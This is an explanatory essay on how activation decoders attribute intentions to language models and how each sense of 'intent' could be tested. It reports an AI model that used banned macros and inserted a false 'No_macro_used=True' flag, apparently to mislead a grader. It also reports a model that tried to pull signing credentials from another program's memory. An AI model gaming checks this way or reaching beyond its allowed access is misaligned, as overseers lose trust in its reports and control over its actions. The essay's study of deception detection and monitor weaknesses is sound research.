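# What "intent" can mean when a language model's activations are decoded, and how each meaning can be tested

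## Activations and the word "intent"

A language model is a program that continues text. To choose each next word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built tools, called activation decoders, that turn these numbers into readable labels or sentences. Some of these attribute a purpose to the model, such as planning to end a line of verse on a certain rhyme or trying to hide something from whoever checks its work. At least one AI company, Anthropic, now consults such statements when it examines a model before release, so it matters what would make them true.

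Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview contains a good test case. During training, the model was given a task and told not to use macros (small programs that automate steps inside an application), Python or scripts. It used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it also defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that had no function in the script. The model wrote nothing about grading, but tasks in this phase of training end in a score. When researchers ran a decoder over the activations from the variable, it produced phrases such as "compliance marker", "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Elsewhere in the session, the decoder produced guesses about what the grader, the program or model that assigns the score, was likely to check. Anthropic interpreted the variable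 as an apparent attempt to fool automated checks.

The system card also cautions that the decoder's output is sometimes fabricated, and that nobody tested whether the hidden "reasoning" about a grader affected what the model wrote.

Suppose the description is true, and the flag was a trick to mislead a grader. Several different facts about the model could make it true. The activations may only have held information about the upcoming line, which a checker would take as proof of compliance. The model may have already planned to use macros and to cover for them with the flag. It may have been aiming for a high score, and would have found some other cover if flags had been useless. Or the assistant character the model plays may tend to declare that it has followed instructions whether or not it has, in any kind of task, with or without a grader. The same description fits all four possibilities,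 but they predict different behavior. For example, telling the model that the grader ignores variable names should lead it to look for another disguise if it was aiming for a high score, but the flag should still appear if false declarations are just a habit of the character.

Another, less impressive possibility is that the decoder inferred the purpose from the ban on macros, the macro, and the flag denying the macro. Most human readers would guess at a trick from the same evidence.

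### What an activation is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; `No_macro_used=True` becomes several tokens. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, or only from earlier positions if the model writes left to right. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately.

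Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that studies the inner workings of such models, the vectors after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention has made its addition and before the MLP has. (They leave out some rescaling steps.) This running total is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have written to it so far. An activation, in the sense that matters for decoders, is the vector at one layer and one token position. A script of a thousand tokens, run through a model with eighty layers, yields eighty thousand of them, and the decoder in the macro case read them one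 at a time.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. So the model wrote its flag one token at a time, and it could carry a plan from one token to the next only through the text already written or the activations at earlier positions, which the model can access through attention. If the model ever decided to use macros, that decision had to persist in one of those places or be worked out again at every token.

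A model's activations change with every text, but its weights, the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs compute, stay fixed while it is in use. Training sets the weights, first using a huge body of text and then, in fine-tuning, using narrower examples or tasks chosen to bring out particular behaviour.

### Probes and steering

The oldest kind of decoder in common use is the probe, a small classifier or regression. To build one that recognises nouns, a researcher runs sentences through the model, saves the activation $h$ at each word, labels each word as noun or not, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for nouns and low for other words. If the score still separates nouns from other words in sentences not used for fitting, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple formula can extract. Barez and colleagues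 date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be decoded from a given layer.

A probe can detect information in a vector even if that information has no effect on the model's next token. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that even a probe for deceptive reasoning needs a follow-up experiment that intervenes on the model before anyone can rule out a false alarm.

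Steering is the most common such intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, then looks at what it writes. One version, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha \,\lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

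Here $\Delta$ is the direction of the push and $\alpha$ is its strength as a fraction of the activation's length. The evidence that the representation matters would be much stronger if pushing along a supposed "grader" direction made false flags more common and pushing along random directions did not.

In another Mythos Preview session, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit (a change to shared code that carries a cryptographic signature). The model lacked the credentials to sign, so it searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's live memory. Anthropic steered the model along a direction that seemed to represent unsafe and risky code. When steered away from that direction, the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model now tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse.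 Someone who knew only the direction's label would probably have expected steering towards it to make the model's behaviour riskier.

### Where the labels come from

The noun probe works because people can say which words are nouns, but they have no comparable way to say when a model is "trying to mislead the grader." Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of reliable labels is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must already have a view about the model's beliefs and goals. They think claims about these are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no fact that settles them.

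Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have wanted its owner to form this false belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical helps somewhat, because a dog that keeps whining regardless is more likely acting from habit. The same doubt applies to a model they discuss that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in harsher terms. It could be working out how to hide something each time, or it could have a reflex with no further awareness behind it. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but say it would take more investigation to tell. The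 macro flag can be read in the same two ways. If markers of that sort ever earned reward, training could have left the model with only a tendency to produce them.

One substitute for labels is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. When a model writes that it means to deceive, the label is usually clear. But this method counts a case as honest whenever the model doesn't state such an intent. Someone who labelled the macro session from its written reasoning would have had to call it benign, and a decoder that disagreed would have been marked wrong.

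The decoder in the macro case is a natural language autoencoder, which is trained without labels to write descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Rebuilding the activation is an indirect check. It gives some assurance that the description carries information about the activation, but a description could pass equally well whether the activation encoded a plan to deceive or only a good prediction of a deceptive-looking line.

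### Intending, acting intentionally, and acting with an intention

Part of the difficulty is that the word "intent" was already ambiguous before computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses. A writer can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, which is about the future and may involve doing nothing yet. She can be typing intentionally, which describes an action under way. And she can be typing with the intention of producing an opening sentence, which states the purpose of that action.

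The division comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped most later work. She did not think the word was ambiguous. In a passage that Holton reproduces for his students in *Anscombe I*, she warns that looking at only one use leads people to say false things about the others, for instance that intention always concerns the future. On her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason.

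Her best-known example is a man working a pump. He moves his arm up and down, pumps water, refills a house's tank and, because the water is poisoned, poisons the people inside. These are all true descriptions of the same arm movement. They can be ordered so that each gives an intention he has in doing what the previous one describes: he moves his arm to pump, pumps to refill the tank, and refills the tank to poison the household.

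The macro flag has the same structure. The model produced some tokens, defined a variable, declared the script free of macros and made the script look compliant to a checker. People can accept all four descriptions and still disagree about how many of them the model intended. The decoder's phrases also differ on this. "Compliance marker" fits the third description, while "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" fits the fourth and presents it as the flag's purpose.

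Now suppose the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, this is not the kind of answer to "Why?" that marks an action as intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, he poisons people intentionally even though he never intended to. On either view, knowing that something will happen differs from aiming at it. A model could likewise have activations that register that a checker will be fooled, while nothing in the model is directed at fooling it. Decoded "awareness" of a grader is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that a decoded "trick" reflects an aim to deceive.

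Philosophers also disagree about whether intention is an inner state at all. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional attributes to it some extra feature present at the time. If she is right, no single vector at the flag could be the intention, however well someone decoded it. Finding the intention would mean examining how the parts of the whole stretch of behaviour fit together, and what the model would treat as a reason for it. Most philosophers of action since the late 1970s have instead treated intention as a state of mind that helps to explain what people do, which is something one could try to decode.

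Michael Bratman's version of this second view is the most useful for testing a decoder. *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts from the future-directed case and treats intentions as parts of plans. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one. To *intend* both would be irrational, because plans must be consistent with each other and with the facts if they are to coordinate anything. Plans are also partial. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes them as settling some questions early, which then raises the problem of how to carry them out and rules out some of the answers. On this account, an intention affects planning before the action occurs, and this should leave traces such as dropped options and preparatory steps that would otherwise make no sense.

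Bratman also argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. He tries for both anyway because that improves his chances of hitting one, and by skill he hits the first. He hits it intentionally, but if he therefore intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the second. He would then have two intentions he knew to be incompatible, even though his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending *something*, though not necessarily the thing done. Critics reply that this posits more intention-like states than necessary. If Bratman is right, a search of the activations for an advance plan to mislead the grader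 could find nothing even when the model misled it intentionally, because the model might have planned only to get the script accepted.

### The user's intent and the model's

In much of the engineering literature, "intent" means what the user wants. A customer-service system sorts incoming messages into intents such as "cancel order", and a safety filter looks for malicious intent in a request. A helpful model has to work out what its user wants, so its activations will carry that information. A decoder can report it correctly without revealing anything about the model's own aims.

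The decoded text often doesn't show whose intent it describes. The phrase "Possibly to cheat detection", for example, has no grammatical subject. In the credentials session, the user wanted a signed commit, and the model searched another program's memory to get one. A decoded phrase about pushing a signed commit would apply to the user, and perhaps also to the model to the extent that it had adopted the user's goal. The decoder produced roughly a phrase about extracting secrets, which could only apply to the model.

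Sometimes the decoded material concerns only the user. An early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions decoded from activations well before the reply focused on the user being a native Russian speaker. This is a guess about the user, and classifying it as a plan would be a mistake. Anthropic had a related problem when it scanned training sessions for internal signs of deception and similar concepts. The same signs appeared when the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, so the researchers had to remove those cases before they could look for misconduct.

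Smith and colleagues examine an exchange in which the user's intent and the model's conflict. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and asks for only a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's goal, which would be odd if it meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was trying to refuse while still following the format. A decoder that returned "intent to build a weapon" at that letter would correctly identify the user's intent but leave the model's unknown.

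## How a decoder turns an activation into a description

A probe built to detect "intent to build a weapon" can return only that label, because a researcher chose it in advance. A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and writes about them in ordinary sentences, so it can mention things nobody thought to ask about, such as the supposedly Russian-speaking user. The two main kinds are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe them unprompted. Both can produce a sentence about intent, but training doesn't reward either for getting the intent right.

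### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on LatentQA, a method Pan and colleagues published in 2024 that trains a language model to answer free-form questions about activations. Earlier decoders of this sort each covered one topic, such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or its beliefs about the user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted an oracle that would take any question. They started with a copy of the target model, the model under study, and trained a small set of weights added to it.

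Suppose someone wants to ask about three activations from layer 18, collected while the target model read a film review. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer number, three question marks that serve as placeholders, and the question, for example whether the sentiment is positive. As the oracle processes this prompt, the software changes its activation $h_i$ at each placeholder, in layer 1, to

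$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the target model's activation. This is the steering formula given earlier with a strength of 1, used here to feed information in. The rescaling gives $v_i$ the same length as the vector already in place, so the oracle receives its direction but not its length. From then on the oracle can attend to the placeholders as it would to words.

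The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about system prompts. For example, the assistant has instructions to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must describe the assistant's tone from the activations. Others are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle must predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the stretch of text the activations come from. Any text can supply examples of this last task.

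In every case the correct answer comes from the text or from a label somebody gave it, so the oracle is trained to say what a well-informed reader of the source would say. No example pairs an activation with an independently established fact about what the model was trying to do. The system-prompt questions come closest, but there "the assistant is trying to sound like a pirate" counts as correct because the instructions called for it, regardless of what was happening inside the model. If someone asked an oracle about the macro flag, nothing in this training would favour the model's real purpose over the purpose most people would read into the line.

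Oracles can nevertheless report some things that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on twenty models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models trained to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Another test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies and gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models identified details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions when asked in words.

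The test closest to intent used models fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An auditing program gave the oracle the difference between activations before and after the fine-tuning, then used its answers to form a hypothesis about the model. The average score was 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. It's unclear how much this result reflects a weakness in the oracle, since most of these models behaved well outside their narrow subject and there may have been little else to find.

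Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle, which they never trained to express uncertainty, often guesses when its confidence is low. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by about 10%. One rewording replaced an open question about why the assistant had answered as it did with a question that suggested ethical concern as the reason. In another case, which involved a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions because a question supplies a cue that the oracle can build a plausible answer around. For example, the question "Is the model trying to mislead the grader?" contains the hypothesis being tested.

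An oracle can also fail to report something that is there. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play the same guessing game with one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". Instead it was especially bad. On models that gave hints and whose fine-tuning consisted only of the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the exact word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret managed 71%, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. (The 94% is so far above the earlier 21% probably in part because Karvonen and colleagues used models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat, which makes the secret harder to read.)

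A linear probe on the oracle's late activations could still identify the word well above chance. Removing the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23 made the right word more probable again, so the fault seems to lie in how the oracle turns this information into words. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse direct questions, and the experiment covers only one base model and five words. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an oracle's failure to mention a hidden aim as evidence that there is none, especially if its developers trained it on activations from the model they suspect.

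### Natural language autoencoders

For the decoder in the macro case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with no specific question about it. At one position in that prompt, the software inserts the activation $h$, multiplied by a constant, in place of a word's starting vector. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of four or five short snippets.

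The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and sees neither $h$ nor the original text. A learned formula (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$, written $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

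as small as possible, over many activations and the descriptions sampled for them. Every activation is first scaled to length 1.

To make this error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error of a lazy reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the mean activation $\bar h$. The fraction of variance explained is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

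The reconstruction score is 0 if reconstructions from the descriptions are no better than the baseline guess, and 1 if they are perfect. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the baseline's.

Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so training needs a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

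The prompt for these summaries asked Claude to list the features a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what it must be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted the verbalizer to start out close to its eventual task, and they acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, so that Claude would not be guessing at the thoughts of an assistant character. An NLA therefore first learns to describe a model's thoughts by imitating guesses that another model made from the text.

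After the warm start, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more probable. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after the warm start. FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each further gain takes many more steps than the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

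The descriptions also become more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, and scores rose on all of them for three Claude models, though the Opus 4.6 decoder improved only from 83% to 86% on one test. However, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that longer training can hurt performance on some auditing tests.

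Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, also trained with a supervised warm start followed by reinforcement learning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

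The loss rewards a phrase such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" only if it helps the reconstructor get closer to $h$. It also weighs information by how much of the vector it accounts for, which need not match how much it affects the model's behaviour. If an aim to deceive accounted for only a small part of the activation, a verbalizer could leave it out with almost no increase in the loss, even if that part determined what the model did next.

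### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news explains what the activation does. If deleting the explanation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score is no evidence for the explanation. If the reconstruction does change, the score depends on where the explanation moved the vector, so a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well if its wording moved the vector to the same place.

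These explanations predict different behaviour when someone changes the activation, so an intervention could distinguish them. Reconstruction does not test those predictions. In the macro case, "compliance marker" might be enough to reconstruct the activation at the flag, and the description could include the claim about a trick even if that claim did not improve the reconstruction.

The best reply comes from an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They ran the Opus 4.6 decoder on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims from the descriptions and judge each against the text. Then they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. So the reconstructor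 responds to something correlated with truth, and training an NLA to reconstruct well should somewhat favor true claims. Explanatory words can also affect what the model writes. For example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steering with the difference can change the model's rhyme.

Šekrst and Geld accept both findings but deny that they rescue the criterion. The deleted claims were all about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. We would also expect the same ordering if the reconstructor responded only to closeness to the text, since true claims about a text tend to be closest to it, followed by related falsehoods. The description in the rhyme example was tested by steering, not by the reconstruction score.

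Their answer seems right about intent, though they concede more than they acknowledge. Given the deletion data, reconstruction is weak evidence that a claim about the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the trend is too noisy to settle individual claims. The same comparison can't be made for claims about purpose in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which of those claims are true.

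Denamganaï shows with a short proof that the gap can't be closed by demanding a higher score. Write AV for the verbalizer, and let $\sigma$ be any one-for-one exchange of texts, for example one that swaps "trick" and "courtesy" wherever they occur. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes and undo it before the reconstructor reads. Then

$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

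Every reconstruction and its scores stay the same, but a person reading the output would now read that the macro flag was a courtesy. The proof shows only that such a swap is possible. A warm start on normal English makes it unlikely, and Denamganaï accepts that good reconstruction and truthful description may go together in the NLAs that training actually produces.

How closely accurate reconstruction goes with plausible descriptions depends heavily on that warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner replaced Claude's summaries with entirely implausible statements and then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. Denamganaï reports that this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal start. Reinforcement learning had made its statements only slightly more plausible, and 99.3% were still implausible. The judge rated the normal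 NLA's claims plausible about ten times as often, but that was still only 7.6% of them, so the judge may have been very strict.

Denamganaï also tested released NLAs for two open models. Another language model read the descriptions and chose among short accounts of the conversation. It usually picked out the right conversation, but it was only slightly better than its baseline at telling a true account from versions with one or two details changed. This is roughly what Šekrst and Geld would predict.

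### Tests for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while FVE rose. A code hidden in fluent English would be harder to notice. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. If word choice or order carried hidden information, the reconstructor should have done much worse on the altered versions. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. FVE fell a lot when they cut descriptions to two or three sentences or rewrote them to remove contradictions, but both changes also remove content.

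Another approach is to replace the reconstructor with one that never trained with the verbalizer. Denamganaï had reconstructors rank true and false accounts of a conversation by how closely each matched the description. On descriptions from Qwen's NLA, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor scored about 12 percentage points higher than Qwen's. That advantage reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, which remains unexplained. Anurin, whose results Denamganaï summarises, also fed one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. Reconstruction worsened by roughly 20 to 60% of the amount that reinforcement learning had improved it.

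Even a description with no code in this sense may not mean what it appears to mean. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an audit that flips a single claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. In some cases the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim even though the claim is false. For a text about Korean historical records, the decoder built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. The name might still help the reconstructor because it points to the right area of history. A French translation would keep the false name, so the description could pass the translation test despite the error. "Trick to fool the grader" could also be false but help the reconstructor, for instance by pointing to scripts that contain suspicious variables.

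### How often descriptions are wrong

Researchers call such invented details confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stays roughly flat during training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased during training in NLAs for the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The groups used different models and different judges, and either difference might explain the disagreement. None of them found that training for reconstruction made confabulation rarer, as one would hope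 if reconstruction rewarded true claims.

Blank and colleagues, also cited by Denamganaï, tested NLAs on Qwen3.6-27B and found that nearly every description contained something the surrounding text contradicted. They concluded that if a decoder's checkable claims are largely false, its uncheckable ones deserve little confidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are less pessimistic, because the errors follow a pattern. Claims about a text's theme, such as that it concerns the records of a Korean dynasty, are true more often than claims about specific details, such as alleged quotations. Most false claims are still related to the subject. They also ran the decoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim decoded from the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, they read descriptions for recurring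 themes and check important findings by other methods.

By these rules, the macro session better supports the idea that the model's activations had something to do with grading, which came up at several points, than the exact phrase about obscuring intent from code-checking heuristics. But the rules come from claims about text that anyone can check. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer decodes all of them. If it tends to produce descriptions of a trick wherever a script contradicts its label, it will repeat that mistake across tokens, and the repetition will look like confirmation.

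## Four things a decoded intention could be about

The decoder's description of the macro flag could refer to the text the model is about to write, a plan, an aim, or a trait of the assistant character. Each of these possible referents needs a definition that an experiment could show is not met.

### What would make each claim true

Anticipated output is information in the activations about what the model will write, whether or not that information guides the writing. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so a model can hold accurate information about a line that it then doesn't write. A single continuation is therefore weak evidence, but researchers can run the model many times from the same point and count how often the described text appears. To show that the activation itself contains the information, they also need to show across many texts that such activations precede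 such continuations more often than other activations do.

A current plan is a representation of a later output or action that causes that output or action and shapes the steps leading to it. A poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" has to choose earlier words that make a rabbit plausible. If a model is planning in the same way, replacing its representation of "rabbit" with that of another ending should change the last word and any earlier words that no longer fit. If only the last word ever changes, the representation had some control over that word, but the model wasn't planning towards it. A plan lasts until the model carries it out or drops it, usually within one task. Researchers can determine whether there was a plan from a single episode if they can rerun it with the representation altered.

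A represented goal is a representation of an outcome that guides the model's choice of actions and keeps doing so when the route to the outcome changes. In the macro session, the outcome might be that the script passes the check, with the flag as one route to it. If the model has this goal, it should try something else when flags stop working, and stop trying when the script is certain to pass anyway. (A model that knows no other route will fail the first test even if it has the goal.) A single episode is informative only if a change like one of these happens during it. The session with the signed commit came close, because the model moved from searching for credentials to reading another program's memory while the signed commit remained the target. But nobody signed the commit for it partway through, so the session doesn't show whether it would then have stopped.

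A persona disposition is a tendency of the character a model is playing, such as the helpful assistant, to act in a certain way across many situations. A single episode can't establish or refute one, because it is a claim about how often the character acts that way. If the model makes false declarations equally often when it plays other characters, the tendency belongs to the model rather than to the assistant character.

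| Referent | What makes the claim true | How long it holds | Can one episode settle it? | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated output | The activation carries information about text the model is likely to write | Until that text, often a few tokens or lines | No, though repeated runs from one point can check the predicted text | The text is no likelier after such activations than after others |
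| Current plan | A representation of a later step causes that step and shapes the ones before it | Until the model carries out the plan or drops it | Yes, if researchers can rerun it with the representation changed | The later step, or the approach to it, stays the same when the representation changes |
| Represented goal | A representation of an outcome selects actions, including new ones when the route changes | Through changes of plan, for a task or longer | Only if the route closes or the outcome becomes certain during it | The model ignores another route it knows, or carries on when the outcome is already certain |
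| Persona disposition | The model acts this way more often as this character than as others, in many kinds of situation | As long as the model plays the character, across conversations | No | The behaviour appears in only one kind of task, or equally often under every character |

Persona dispositions are a difficult case for a decoder. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. If so, a decoder that reads activations can at best detect a disposition while it is operating.

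A disposition may also be mistaken for a goal. Chalmers discusses a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers labelled "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered people. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. The direction might mark a trait the model is displaying or an explicit aim to flatter, and the results don't show which.

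### One phrase with different verdicts

Suppose researchers find that the model in the macro session puts a declaration like this one at the top of nearly every script that comes with a ban, whether or not it then obeys the ban. Suppose also that it does this both in training and in ordinary conversations, but only when it plays the assistant, and that it keeps doing it after someone explains that nothing will check the script.

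In that case, "compliance marker" would be true of the anticipated output, because the activations would carry information about a declaration of compliance. It would also be a fair summary of a disposition. "Trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" would be false as a description of a goal, because the flag appears even when there are no heuristics to fool. It would also be false as a description of a plan, because a plan to cover for the macros requires that the upcoming macros influence the flag, and the flag appears with or without them.

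In a different case, the flag appears only when the script breaks the ban and something will score it, and when the model learns that the checker strips out variable names, it writes a misleading comment instead. If a representation of passing the check drives these choices, "trick" correctly describes a goal. It could still be wrong about the assistant's character, since the assistant might freely admit its mistakes when no score is involved. Whether the model also had a plan depends on when it decided to use macros. The flag is at the top of the script, so if the model wrote it first and only later resorted to macros, it was not yet covering for anything when it wrote the flag.

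Two people could therefore score the same decoded phrase against the same facts, one marking it right and the other wrong, and both be correct, because each took the phrase to be about something different.

### How one leads to another

The four can form a chain. An assistant disposed to please whoever evaluates it may come to aim for a high score when given a graded task. That aim may lead it to plan to use macros and hide this with a flag, and the plan produces the line of code. Chalmers imagines recording the later part of such a chain in a "thought log", a list of a system's attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess game contains the goal of winning, an 80% confident judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

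The chain can stop at any point. The eager assistant may spend a whole conversation on recipes, with nothing to score well on. A system may have a goal without a plan. A thermostat has, in Chalmers's loose sense, the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, but it only reacts to the current temperature. A model may also plan a line that it never writes because the user interrupts.

The later links can also occur without the earlier ones. A model copying out a list can have good information about the next item without a plan to reach it. A goal can come from the prompt and have nothing to do with character. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model steered a conversation about breakfast towards bananas, but this is no reason to think the assistant is generally disposed to make users name fruit. So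 a decoder's success at predicting coming lines is no reason to trust its output about goals, and a goal found in one session is weak evidence about the assistant's character.

### An attitude and its content

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system through its propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude combines a proposition with a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it, supposing it for the sake of argument or intending to bring it about. A decoder has to identify both. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The stance can still be unclear when the full proposition is known. A system that represents the proposition that banks often deny loans to a certain group may believe it or may aim to bring it about.

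The decoder in the macro case rarely supplied the second part. "The checker will accept this script" could be something the model expected, wanted, or was considering as a possibility. "Possibly to cheat detection" fits all three readings, and could also mean the model had noticed how suspicious the line looks.

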